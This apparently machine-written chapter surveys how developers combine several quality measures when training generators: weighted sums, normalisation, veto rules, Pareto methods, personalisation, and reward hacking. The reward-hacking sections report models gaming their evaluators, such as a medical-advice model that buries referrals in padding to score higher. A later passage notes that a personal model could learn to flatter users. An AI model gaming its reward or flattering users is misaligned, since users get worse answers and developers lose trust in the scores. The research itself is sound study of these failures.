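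## Combining several measures of quality in training

A museum can score a landing page separately on whether it gives the opening hours, whether visitors would like it and whether it is cluttered. People can read the three scores without combining them, but training needs an ordering of pages, because making one page more probable makes others less probable. The developer therefore has to combine the measures at some stage. She can combine the scores themselves, combine the training signals computed from them, or average models trained on different measures. She can also train one model on many combinations of the measures and let its user choose among them.

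### The weighted sum and its faults

Most developers multiply each score by a weight and add the results:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

Equal weights don't give measures equal influence if their scales differ. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator with four evaluators, including ICT, which scores how well a picture matches its text, and HP, which predicts human preference. For one prompt, ICT's scores had a standard deviation of 0.09 and HP's only 0.0006. If a developer added the two scores, a typical difference in ICT would count 150 times as much as one in HP. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn written music into programs, warns that high-variance measures can dominate training even when the developer meant the others to matter.

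A weighted sum also lets a high score on one measure offset a failure on another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this effect in medical advice by training Qwen3-4B on weighted lists of criteria. The model's score on criteria of that kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, written by physicians to check whether an answer gets the key decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text.

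The researchers could see the problem in the reward before any training. They edited 300 of the original model's answers and found that naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. A museum could run the same check by removing the opening hours from one copy of a page, adding decorative icons to another, and seeing which edit changes the reward more.

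Next they grouped the same criteria and gave credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group. The physicians' score rose to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Asking the judge for one overall mark on the whole list worked about as well (36.7), but making answers 42% shorter barely helped (27.1).

For writing, by contrast, training on the ordinary weighted sum raised the corresponding score by 16 points, and judges who saw no criteria nearly always preferred the trained model's texts to the original model's. The researchers don't know why. One possible reason is that strengths in creative work can often legitimately make up for weaknesses, as when a wonderful narrator carries a thin plot. In medical advice, a reminder to drink water can't make up for a missing emergency referral. Developers should therefore consider, for each pair of measures, whether a high score on one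 may make up for a low score on the other.

Choosing the weights is a judgment of taste, as the dark museum page and the walk-through gallery showed. The weights may also not have the intended effect. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for solving mathematics problems and for keeping its answers under 4,000 tokens. Halving the weight on length changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult competition, by no more than about one percentage point. The share clearly rose only when they cut the weight to a quarter. Writing a short answer is much easier than writing a correct one, so the model learned to be brief almost regardless of the weight.

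### Pareto-optimal outputs

Some outputs can be compared without weighting the measures. One output *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. An output is *Pareto-optimal* if no available output dominates it, and the *Pareto front* is the set of all Pareto-optimal outputs.

| Page | Craft | Originality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 9 |
| C | 5.5 | 5.5 |
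| D | 5 | 3 |

Pages A and C both dominate page D. The three pages other than D are Pareto-optimal, because improving on any of them in one respect means doing worse in the other.

With these scores, though, no choice of weights ranks C first, even if a museum wants that compromise. If the weights add up to 1 and craft has weight w, A scores 3 + 6w and B scores 9 − 6w. At least one of these is always 6 or more, while C always scores 5.5.

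Pareto optimality doesn't determine which of A, B and C is best either, and it rules out fewer pages as the number of measures grows. If the measures are unrelated, an average of 2.7 out of eight pages are Pareto-optimal with two measures, and 5.8 with four. Real measures usually overlap, which lowers these numbers, but a developer with many measures will still have to choose among several Pareto-optimal pages.

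### Putting the measures on a common scale

One remedy for mismatched scales is to *normalise* each measure separately before adding, by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does with a single reward. Suppose one evaluator marks a page's appeal from 0 to 100 and another marks its legibility from 0 to 1:

| Page | Appeal | Legibility | Plain sum | Sum after normalising each |
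|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 0.2 | 70.2 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 62 | 0.9 | 62.9 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 55 | 0.8 | 55.8 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 53 | 0.5 | 53.5 | −1.41 |

The plain sum picks the most attractive page even though hardly anyone can read it. After normalisation, the second page wins clearly.

Summing the scores before normalising them can also lose information. Suppose two answers each take two pass-or-fail tests, and one answer fails both. GRPO, which sums first, gives the other answer the same advantage whether it passes one test or both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. Normalising each test separately makes the advantage for passing both twice as large as for passing one. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, argues more generally that summing first erases any difference between outputs with the same total.

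Normalising each score separately doesn't always preserve such differences. Suppose two of three answers pass only the first test, and the third passes only the second. With equal weights, each answer's two normalised scores cancel out, although Liu and colleagues present this as a case their method handles.

Normalising also amounts to choosing weights, since it makes one standard deviation of appeal worth one standard deviation of legibility. If all four pages are almost equally legible, tiny differences in legibility count as much as large differences in appeal. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits a related problem, in which the best output in a bad group earns full marks. It stretches each criterion's scores within a group, but caps them at half credit if no output exceeds a threshold on that criterion.

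The evidence for separate normalisation comes mostly from tasks with checkable answers. Over five runs, a small model's accuracy at using software tools was 32.8% with Liu and colleagues' method, compared with 30.2% when summing before normalising. For image generators, Golan, Finkelson and colleagues (2026) found in *ParetoSlider* that early and late merging reached a similar range of trade-offs. The main effect of late merging was to space those trade-offs more evenly.

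### Thresholds and penalties

A developer who doesn't want a model to improve on one measure while getting worse on a more important one can count the less important measure only when the output passes a threshold on the other. Liu and colleagues gave the reward for brevity only to correct answers. With separate normalisation, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the weight on brevity also had a more predictable effect than before.

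Yu and colleagues apply thresholds to the whole reward. They label each criterion essential or additional, and set the reward to zero if an output fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. For a museum page, the opening hours could be essential and an elegant animation additional. But if all eight pages omit the hours, they all get zero and the generator learns nothing from them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* combined all criteria into one all-or-nothing test and had a similar problem, because about two thirds of the groups of answers then received identical rewards.

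Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, used a milder rule for creative writing. Their example is a request for an advertising slogan that starts with "X" and has at most 15 words. A slogan that broke the rules scored 9.0 for quality and one that followed them 8.9, so training on quality alone would favour the rule-breaker. They subtract a penalty from every rule-breaking text, just large enough to put all of them below the group's average:

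δ = (n·r_max + n·γ − Σrᵢ) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of texts, k the number that break a rule, r_max the highest score among those that do, and γ the required distance below the average. If three texts score 9, 8 and 2, only the second breaks a rule, and γ is 1, then the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4. The scores become 9, 4 and 2. The second is now below the average of 5, so training makes that text less probable. Unlike a fixed weight, the penalty grows when rule-breaking texts score well.

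Liao and colleagues tested several rewards on Qwen2.5-32B. IFEval measures how often a model follows checkable instructions, such as a word limit.

| Reward | WritingBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 83.4% |
| Writing quality only | 7.05 | 80.4% |
| Rule-following only | 5.73 | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 84.0% |
| Quality with penalty | 7.34 | 87.1% |
| Quality with penalty, uninformative prompts removed | 7.93 | 86.7% |

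The penalty improved rule-following, but most of the gain on WritingBench over the simple average seems to come from removing prompts on which all the texts scored very high, all scored very low or all broke the rules. In a human evaluation of 200 requests, the full method won outright against the average in 33.5% of cases and against quality alone in 45.5%. The paper's headline win rate of 72.75% equals 45.5% plus half of the remaining cases, which would be fair only if all those cases were ties.

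### The Arena text-to-image study

The most detailed test of these methods on images is *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, by Yuanhao Ban and colleagues (October 2026). All six researchers work at Arena Intelligence, which runs a website where people compare two images made from the same prompt by unnamed models and vote for the better one. The company ranks the models by these votes.

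Their preference reward comes from a Bradley–Terry model based on Qwen3.6-27B. They trained it on about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators, after removing careless voters and poor prompts. It captures general appeal but often misses when an image leaves out something in the prompt.

A second measure, faithfulness, is how well the output matches the content requested in the prompt. Gemini 3 Pro turned 10,000 training prompts into about 182,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a logo is round. During training, a vision-language model answers the prompt's questions about each output, and the reward is the share of yes answers. If the logo is missing, the answers to questions about its shape count as no.

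Rewarding a generator only for what is present in its output can encourage clutter. Asked for toys formed out of steam above a cup of tea, a generator trained on preference and faithfulness added a solid wooden horse. The researchers therefore wrote about 26,000 constraint questions, which check for things that shouldn't be there.

These constraints don't suit every prompt. "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" leaves little room for additions, while "cat in red moccasins" leaves more. A language model labelled 3,140 prompts as strict, 4,443 as neutral and 2,405 as open, and a *gate* switches on the constraint reward only for the strict ones. On a sample of 400 prompts, people's judgements of which were strict matched the labels 89.5% of the time.

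Ban and colleagues normalised each measure over the whole batch of 1,152 images, gave all three a weight of 1 and trained FLUX.2-dev, an open image generator. They then examined 205 failures and found two recurring faults. The generator added garbled writing that nobody had requested, and it made pictures look like photographs when the prompt asked for an illustration. They built a detector for each fault and started a second training run in which the detectors could *veto* the preference reward:

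z̄_pref = z_pref − v · max(z_pref, 0)

R = z̄_pref + z_faith + g · z_constr

The z values are the normalised scores, v is 1 if a relevant detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, and g is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for the rest. The veto removes a positive preference score but leaves a negative one alone. Take two images for a prompt that isn't strict:

| Image | Preference | Faithfulness | Fault found | Plain sum | Sum after veto |
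|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +2.0 | −0.5 | Yes | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Y | +0.3 | +0.5 | No | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Image X ranks above image Y under the plain sum but below it under the veto. Y gets no bonus for having no fault, because a bonus would let the generator raise its score by leaving out all writing, even from a shop sign that needed some.

Despite the veto, a flagged image can still win if its faithfulness is very high. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, uses a stricter veto, in which a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for both the final answer and the positive criteria.

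To compare the rewards, Gemini 3.5 Flash judged each trained generator's images against the original's on 1,000 prompts, in both orders:

| Reward | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness only | 0.366 |
| Preference only | 0.507 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.589 |
| Both, with constraints on every prompt | 0.605 |
| Both, with constraints on strict prompts only | 0.642 |
| The same, with detectors added to the sum | 0.526 |
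| The same, with detectors as a veto | 0.635 |

The veto worked much better than adding the detectors to the sum. This was also true with a second judge, GPT-5.4, and when PickScore replaced the researchers' preference model. But the run with the veto did not beat the run without detectors (0.635 against 0.642). The experiment therefore supports using a veto if a developer needs a detector, but it does not show that these detectors improved the images overall.

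The evidence for the gate is less consistent. The gate raised the win rate from 0.605 to 0.642 with Gemini as the judge, but only from 0.556 to 0.562 with GPT-5.4. With PickScore, the improvement was clear under both judges. Each result comes from a single random seed and the best of five saved versions, chosen on the same 1,000 prompts, so small differences could easily be luck.

More votes helped too. Ban and colleagues repeated the training without detectors, using earlier versions of their preference model:

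| Pairs seen by the preference model | Win rate of the trained generator |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.537 |
| 100,000 | 0.607 |
| 500,000 | 0.611 |
| About 5.6 million | 0.642 |

The first tenfold increase in votes brought a larger gain than all the later votes combined. The smaller versions were snapshots from one training run, so they also had fewer updates, and the comparison can't fully separate the effect of more data from the effect of longer training. PickScore was trained on about 500,000 choices but led to a win rate of only 0.581, so the number of votes isn't the only thing that matters.

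Finally, the researchers entered their models in Arena's public ranking. Their best version of FLUX.2-dev scored 1,202 Elo points and the original scored 1,133. This 69-point gain gives the new version about a 60% chance of beating the original, and it is well outside the margins of error of 13 and 14 points. For Ideogram 4, a stronger open model, the same approach without detectors raised the score by about 20 points.

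These votes are better evidence than a model judge's judgments, because real users cast them without knowing which model made which image. But the company runs the ranking, and the preference model was trained on votes from the same site. The result shows that the method pleases Arena's voters, who may not share the taste of a museum's designers.

### Averaging models and leaving the choice open

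The version that gained 69 points was an average of two models, one trained without detectors and one with the veto. Each run had left FLUX.2-dev's own parameters unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones, called a *LoRA adapter*. The researchers averaged the changes that the two adapters make to the model. This merger happens after training and combines parameters instead of scores.

The two models often failed on different prompts. The model without detectors clearly lost to the original on 204 prompts and the model with the veto clearly lost on 234, but only 92 prompts were in both groups. The average of the two models won 0.660 of comparisons, against 0.644 for an average of two versions saved during the veto run. Ban and colleagues attribute the advantage to the different rewards, but it could also come from averaging two independent runs. They could have tested this by training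 two models separately with the same reward and averaging them.

A related method, *Rewarded Soups*, trains a separate model on each measure and averages the models in chosen proportions. The developer can then change the balance without further training, but has to store one model per measure. In Ba and colleagues' tests, the averaged models improved all four measures at once on about 11% of images, compared with 12% to 13% for ordinary weighted sums.

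Golan and colleagues instead trained a single model that takes the weights as an input. For each training prompt, the algorithm draws random weights, has the model generate a group of images with them, computes a separate loss for each measure, and combines the losses. The user can then move a slider between, for example, preserving a portrait and following an instruction to turn its subject into a warrior. The model achieved better trade-offs than separate models trained with fixed weights, although this comparison relies mainly on automatic scores. A museum could use such a slider to see a cautious and an adventurous version of its page before choosing, but somebody still has to decide which measures the slider controls.

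### Aiming at the Pareto front

Ba and colleagues tried to avoid explicit weights. Before training, their generator makes 50 images for each prompt, and four evaluators score them. The Pareto-optimal images supply the targets. During training, the method takes the scores of new images that the targets dominate and uses *optimal transport* to find the smallest overall change that would move those scores onto the Pareto front. It then adjusts the generator to reduce the remaining distance to the targets. Each prompt gets its own targets, because a score that is easy to reach for one prompt may be impossible for another without distorting the picture.

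People preferred the new images to the original generator's 76% of the time, to those from a weighted sum 80% of the time, and to those from training on HP alone 61% of the time. The study used 300 prompts, but every reported percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 93, so each comparison may rest on only about 93 judgments.

The method weights the evaluators implicitly, although there are no weights to set. It measures distance by summing the squared differences in each score, so an evaluator whose scores vary more has more influence on what counts as close. The standard deviation is 0.09 for ICT and 0.0006 for HP, so a typical difference in ICT contributes 22,500 times as much to the distance as one in HP.

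The method also uses a vision-language model to detect distorted images during training and remove the evaluator it identifies as the cause. This removed HPS after 200 steps and CLIP after 600, which is equivalent to setting their weights to zero. The weighted sums in the comparison kept all four evaluators, so some of the new method's advantage may come from removing two of them. Comparing the method with a weighted sum of only ICT and HP, each normalised separately, would have tested more fairly whether aiming at the Pareto front helps.

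## Training for different people's tastes

The methods for combining measures can set a different target for each prompt, but two people who type the same prompt still get the same target. Suppose half of a museum's judges like minimal pages, the other half like ornate ones, and both halves find a bland page acceptable:

| Page | Value to the first half | Value to the second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
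| Minimal | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Bland | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ornate | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

If the judges choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, someone in the first half picks the bland page over the minimal one 27% of the time, and someone in the second half does so 88% of the time. Overall, bland beats minimal in 57% of comparisons. By symmetry, it also beats ornate in 57%, while minimal and ornate tie. A preference model trained on the pooled choices scores bland 0.30 higher than the other two, so the generator learns to make bland pages, even though they are nobody's first choice.

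The bland page wins because people reject a page they dislike more reliably than they choose between two pages they like. If everyone always picked the page they valued more, all three pages would tie. The bland page still wins when the judges are split unevenly, until about 65% of them share one taste.

Giving each visitor a page that suits their taste would raise the average value from 2 to 3. Training for the best mix of outputs, as Munos and his co-authors proposed, wouldn't achieve this, because the bland page beats both others and would make up the whole mix.

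The two tastes cannot be detected from the pooled win rates. A single group of like-minded people with scores of 0, 0.30 and 0 would produce exactly the same rates, so the preference model fits perfectly. To detect them, the developer has to know which choices came from the same person. Somebody who picked minimal over ornate will pick minimal over bland about 70% of the time, compared with 43% for the judges as a whole.

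### Keeping the spread of judgments

The smallest change is to predict the distribution of people's judgments of an output, not just their average. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that does this, Distributional Preference Learning. One version estimates the mean and variance of the reward across people. Another divides the possible rewards into categories and estimates how likely each one is.

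In the museum example, the bland page has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0, while the other two each have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A developer can use these figures to tell safe pages from divisive ones. A hospital might rank pages by the ratings the least satisfied visitors would give and choose the bland page. A nightclub might go by the most enthusiastic visitors instead and choose one of the other two.

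The categories can distinguish an even split between 0 and 3 from a smooth spread around 1.5, but the mean and variance can't. Neither version can learn about the split from anonymous comparisons like those above, though ratings would reveal it. As Poddar and colleagues object, knowing the distribution doesn't tell the developer what a particular user would like.

### Choosing one taste

A developer can also deliberately train a model on a single taste. Krea (2025) argued for this when it released the weights of FLUX.1 Krea, an image generator it made with Black Forest Labs. In the company's view, data from many people are useful for qualities with a right answer, such as anatomy or legible text, but mixing tastes makes the model worse. It gave the example of one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who prefers minimalist drawings. Either user's choices could train a good model,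 but a model trained on both users' choices would satisfy neither of them.

According to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, Krea's team found that carefully chosen collections of under a million images worked better than large mixed ones. Public preference datasets had tended to make the pictures symmetrical, soft and bland. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls the model "opinionated" and reports that it did better than earlier open models in human preference tests and matched the company's closed FLUX1.1 [pro]. These results suggest that a model can have a distinctive style without losing popularity. They don't show the argument's main claim, that people who share the model's taste gain more from it than they would from a pooled model.

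In the museum example, a developer who trains only on minimal pages gives half of the visitors a value of 3 and the other half 0. The average is 1.5, which is lower than for bland pages. The strategy works only if the other half can use another developer's model that makes ornate pages, so it suits one of many competing image generators better than a model built into everyone's word processor.

One objection is that this only replaces the crowd's taste with the developer's. Lee and colleagues write that all the human choices in the preference training of Krea 2, Krea's next model, came from in-house annotators who knew the model's strengths and quirks. These annotators probably notice faults that outsiders would miss, but they may also share a company taste. Crowds have biases too, as their preference for attractive faces showed, and a developer who chooses a taste deliberately can at least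 tell users what it is.

### Letting users show what they want

Krea 2 partly addresses the objection by giving users more control over style. When it launched the model in May 2026, Krea (2026) said that most image models can follow complicated instructions about what to show, but tend to make everything look polished and safe.

Users of Krea 2 can supply one or more reference images whose style they like, set how strongly each should count, and describe the content in a text prompt. Cloudflare's programming guide, *Krea 2 Large*, gives a limit of ten images. The main difficulty is separating style from content. For example, a watercolour of a horse can put a horse into a picture of a museum. Lee and colleagues trained the system with a self-supervised method, which needs no human labels, and then with preference training. They don't report how often unwanted content still appears, or whether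 users get closer to the style they had in mind.

Not everyone has a suitable picture, and most prompts are short. Krea 2 therefore includes a *prompt expander*, a language model that turns a short request into a detailed description. To train it, the team had another model shorten detailed image captions into prompts a user might type, then taught the expander to turn those prompts back into detailed captions. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the expander when its descriptions produced good images that stayed faithful to the request.

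The expander could defeat the system's purpose by adding the same safe style to every prompt. To counter this, Lee and colleagues add a reward when images made from the same prompt look different. When they gradually reduced this reward, variety quickly fell, so they kept it throughout training.

A reference image works immediately and requires no record of the user's past choices. But the user has to find one for each new style, and it may be unclear which feature of the image they liked. A system that records many of the user's choices can infer some of these preferences.

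### Learning a person's taste from their choices

Poddar and colleagues introduced *variational preference learning*, which adds a short list of numbers, z, to represent each person. The Bradley–Terry formula stays the same, but an output's score can differ from person to person.

An encoder network estimates z, and the uncertainty of that estimate, from a few of a person's comparisons. The preference model then uses z to score outputs. The two networks are trained together, so z has to contain whatever helps predict that person's choices. A penalty keeps the estimates close to a standard distribution, which stops the encoder from memorising each person's data. The generator can also take z as an input.

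Because the encoder estimates its uncertainty, the system can also pick the questions whose answers would be most informative about a new user. On two language tasks with conflicting preferences, Poddar and colleagues report improvements of 10% to 25% over earlier methods.

However, the preference model can learn to ignore z. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this on datasets that mixed two or four kinds of user, such as those who cared most about honesty and those who cared most about helpfulness. The encoder placed all the users in one cluster, so the model became an ordinary pooled model, which would bring back the museum's bland pages.

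To test for this failure, they reverse every choice a user made and run the encoder again. The average estimate of z changes sign in a working model but hardly changes in a failed one. On a simple dataset about pets, the method worked with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and failed with an 8-billion-parameter one. Kim and Kim suggest that noisy choices make z hard to learn, while the preference model can already predict many choices from the text alone. They add a training loss that requires opposite choices to give opposite estimates, and report better predictions.

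*PAL* (2024) represents people as mixtures of shared types. It learns K *prototypes*, each a point in a space of possible outputs, and gives each person an *ideal point*:

a = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

Here p₁ to p_K are the prototypes, and the person's weights w are never negative and add to 1. The person should prefer whichever output lies closer to a. If one prototype is minimal and the other ornate, a visitor who likes mostly minimal pages might have weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The system learns only a few weights for each new person, but it can't represent a taste outside the range of the prototypes.

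Other methods describe the person in words. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) adds a written persona to the prompt of a model that judges text. For images, *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) trains a model to infer from a few of a user's past choices which criteria matter to that user, and to score new images by those criteria. The model needs no further training for each user. Users could read and correct such a description, which they can't do with a list of numbers.

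### How many examples a person must give

In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a few dozen choices can reveal about a person's taste. They started with about 512 visual attributes, such as art styles and colour palettes, and had a vision-language model mark which were present in each of 50,000 images. Another network compressed these attributes into 50 dimensions, and an evaluator learned to score any image on each dimension. Each person's reward is a sum of these 50 scores, weighted for that person.

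Even 50 weights are a lot to estimate from 15 choices, so Bai and colleagues split each weight into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation. They penalise large deviations, so with little data the model stays close to the average taste.

They tested this on 631 users of the website that supplied PickScore's data, holding back 50 of each user's choices. Personal weights predicted 77.1% of these choices, compared with 69.5% for shared weights. Accuracy also rose by at least 5.5 percentage points for users with only 11 to 20 training pairs.

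These users' other choices had helped to train the evaluator, so a new user might gain less. But when the researchers left the evaluator unchanged and adjusted only the weights, accuracy still rose from 65.9% to 74.7%. The test may also have been fairly easy if some held-out choices used the same prompts as the training pairs.

*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller benefit for people new to the system. Its dataset contains 70,000 ratings of about 5,000 AI-generated images, with 15 people rating each image. A new user rates 15 images, and the system finds the five training users with the most similar taste and blends their profiles. It also uses details such as age and gender.

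For 27 new users, the system correctly predicted which of two images a person had rated higher 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, which makes the same prediction for everyone. On pairs where people disagreed about which image was better, the system was right 55.2% of the time for new users and 61.4% for users in its training data, where guessing would give 50%. Many of the errors involved images with nearly equal ratings. Without such pairs, overall accuracy rose to nearly 80%.

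The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap. Most users in Bai and colleagues' study had supplied more than 60 training pairs, and they had visited the website to make pictures, so their choices may reflect favourite subjects as well as styles. HPSv3 is also a strong baseline. Still, about 15 examples seem enough to predict a person's choices slightly better than a pooled model does, but not to settle most disagreements.

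Better predictions are useful only if they lead to images that people prefer. Bai and colleagues left the image generator unchanged and adjusted the random noise it starts each picture from, in 30 small steps that raised the personal reward. The new images won 63.0% of comparisons with the ordinary ones, while images made by adding a written profile to the prompt won 55.7%. But the users never saw the images, and GPT-5.5 judged the comparisons using profiles it had inferred from ten of each user's choices.

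Maerten and colleagues did ask the users. A language model rewrote each prompt in 20 ways, an image generator drew the results, and the personal model picked the best as the starting point for the next round. They did this for six people from the training data, who then compared the images without knowing how they were made:

| What guided the rewriting | Elo score | Expected win rate against the original prompt's image |
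|---|---|---|
| The viewer's own taste | 1,065 | 57% |
| Another participant's taste | 1,038 | 53% |
| Nothing (original prompt) | 1,016 | 50% |
| HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Q-Align, another general evaluator | 922 | 37% |

Nearly half of the improvement over the original prompt also appeared when the images were optimised for somebody else, so that part wasn't personal. An image made for the viewer would beat one made for another participant only about 54% of the time. The effect is real and in the direction the researchers hoped for, but it's small and based on six people's tastes.

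### Who people are and how they judge

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* suggests that guessing an individual's taste from age or nationality works poorly, at least when people judge chatbots, so these traits may be of little help to a developer who has no past choices from a user. Prolific's business is supplying human participants for research, so it benefits if developers conclude that they need to measure people in more detail.

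In the HUMAINE study, members of the public in the UK and US talked to two unnamed chatbots about a topic of their choice. They then compared the chatbots on task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and ethics, and picked an overall winner. By June 2026, 23,707 people had cast 50,769 votes with a clear winner.

Prolific classified the votes by how the four comparisons related to the overall choice. In about 42% of votes, nearly all the comparisons favoured the winner. In 41%, the choice depended on some of the qualities while the rest were tied. In the other 17%, the person picked a winner they had marked as worse on at least one quality. When Prolific divided these groups into finer patterns, people repeated a pattern they had shown before 2.7 times as often as expected by chance, even with different chatbots and topics.

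Age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the differences in how people judged. The association between demographic group and judging style was about 0.05 on Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1. Still, slight individual tendencies add up over thousands of votes, so some chatbots ranked three or four places higher in one country than in the other. Maerten and colleagues similarly found that optimising images for younger users with their model produced more saturated colours, though this shows what the model had learned about age groups, not what any one young person wants.

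People can judge consistently without having a stable taste, for example by picking the same chatbot on every question to finish quickly. Prolific found that a single factor explained 65% of the variation in people's answers, which suggests that many people formed one overall impression and used it throughout.

Knowing the person also didn't help Prolific predict which chatbot they would choose. Its models were right about 66% of the time, and giving a language model the person's own past reasoning changed this by only about one percentage point. Models that divided people into hidden groups didn't help either. These results seem to conflict with Bai and colleagues', possibly because Prolific had less data on each person. Its average participant had cast only about two votes, and just 2,386 had made five or more comparisons, while Bai and colleagues had at least 11 pairs per person. People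 may also agree more about useful answers than about attractive pictures. Prolific hasn't yet asked people to repeat the same comparisons, so it can't tell how many of the wrong predictions are due to differences in taste and how many to people choosing inconsistently.

### Getting only what one already likes

A personal model can also serve people too narrowly. Bai and colleagues warn that personalised generation may reinforce biased preferences, and that a record of someone's choices may reveal sensitive information. Neither their study nor the one by Maerten and colleagues followed users over time, so the size of the narrowing effect is unknown.

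Suppose the museum's system learns that a visitor likes minimal pages and shows her nothing else. Her later choices will all be between minimal pages, so they can't show whether she would now enjoy an ornate one. Each new choice only makes the system more confident about which minimal pages she likes.

The form of the reward can make this worse. Bai and colleagues' formula ignores what the person has already seen, so the tenth near-identical picture scores as high as the first. The formula is also a weighted sum, so more of a quality the person likes always raises the score, but someone who chose the more colourful of two muted pictures may not want a garish one. PAL's ideal point avoids this second problem because the reward falls once an output goes past that point.

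For chatbots, a personal model could also learn a user's weaknesses. In Prolific's data, the more flattering answer won slightly more often even after accounting for which chatbots were better overall. A model trained on the choices of someone who especially enjoys flattery would learn to flatter that person more.

One remedy is to set aside some outputs for exploration. If the museum shows the visitor an ornate page one time in ten and she still dislikes it, the average value of her pages falls from 3 to 2.7, still above the 2 she would get from bland pages. Poddar and colleagues' method could reduce this loss by picking the comparisons most informative about her taste. The developer can also subtract reward for outputs that closely resemble what she has recently seen, and let her view, edit or switch off her profile.

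## Reward hacking and loss of variety under heavy training

Long training on one reward can also narrow a generator's output, even without any record of a user's taste. This can happen through *reward hacking*, in which the generator raises its reward by exploiting the evaluator's mistakes, so a museum's pages look worse as their scores rise. In *mode collapse*, the generator keeps making nearly the same page, though every page may be good. A more accurate evaluator helps against reward hacking but doesn't necessarily prevent mode collapse.

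### Images that score well and look wrong

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro on several rewards, for up to about 3,000 steps each. These included HPSv2, a preference model; GDino, which uses an object detector to check whether the requested objects are present; and ORM, a fine-tuned vision-language model that judges whether the picture matches the prompt. The researchers also combined HPSv2 and GDino.

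Training on HPSv2 produced vivid colours and then oversaturated ones, as it had with FLUX.1-dev in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The HPSv2 score kept rising while the pictures matched their prompts less and less. By contrast, GDino and ORM produced simple scenes centred on one object, which scored worse for looks. Combining HPSv2 with GDino made training steadier, but the pictures were still oversaturated.

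All of these rewards also led to *structural artifacts*, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why the rewards hadn't discouraged them, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair had the same prompt, but only one had artifacts. They then checked whether each evaluator gave the clean picture the higher score, counting a tie as half right:

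| Evaluator | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic Score (the LAION predictor) | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPSv2 did no better than guessing. Aesthetic Score did worse: it favored the damaged picture by a margin that guessing would produce only about one time in 50, so training on it might encourage artifacts. The main fault of GDino and ORM was that they usually missed the damage and gave both pictures the same score. When their scores differed, they were right about three quarters of the time.

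Hong and colleagues built a detector, ArtifactReward, to fill this gap. It prompts an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to say whether a picture contains artifacts, and uses the probability of "no" as the score. The researchers left the model's weights unchanged and used about 200 labelled pictures to improve the prompt. A program repeatedly generated new wordings based on the mistakes and kept the best. The final prompt mentions irregular lighting and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. If the 202 test pairs include any of those 200 pictures, the 80% is somewhat too high.

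When the detector was added to the reward, GPT-4o rated the pictures as more realistic but slightly less attractive. For the smaller version of Janus-Pro trained on HPSv2, realism rose from 0.45 to 0.58 and the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. For the larger version, training on HPSv2 alone had lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47, and adding the detector raised it to 0.66. Hong and colleagues attribute the aesthetic loss to less exaggerated colour, which suggests that GPT-4o also gives higher scores to vivid pictures. A developer could instead use such a detector as a veto, like those in the Arena study. Either way, the detector gets one pair in five wrong, and a generator can exploit those errors.

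### Opposite biases and shared biases

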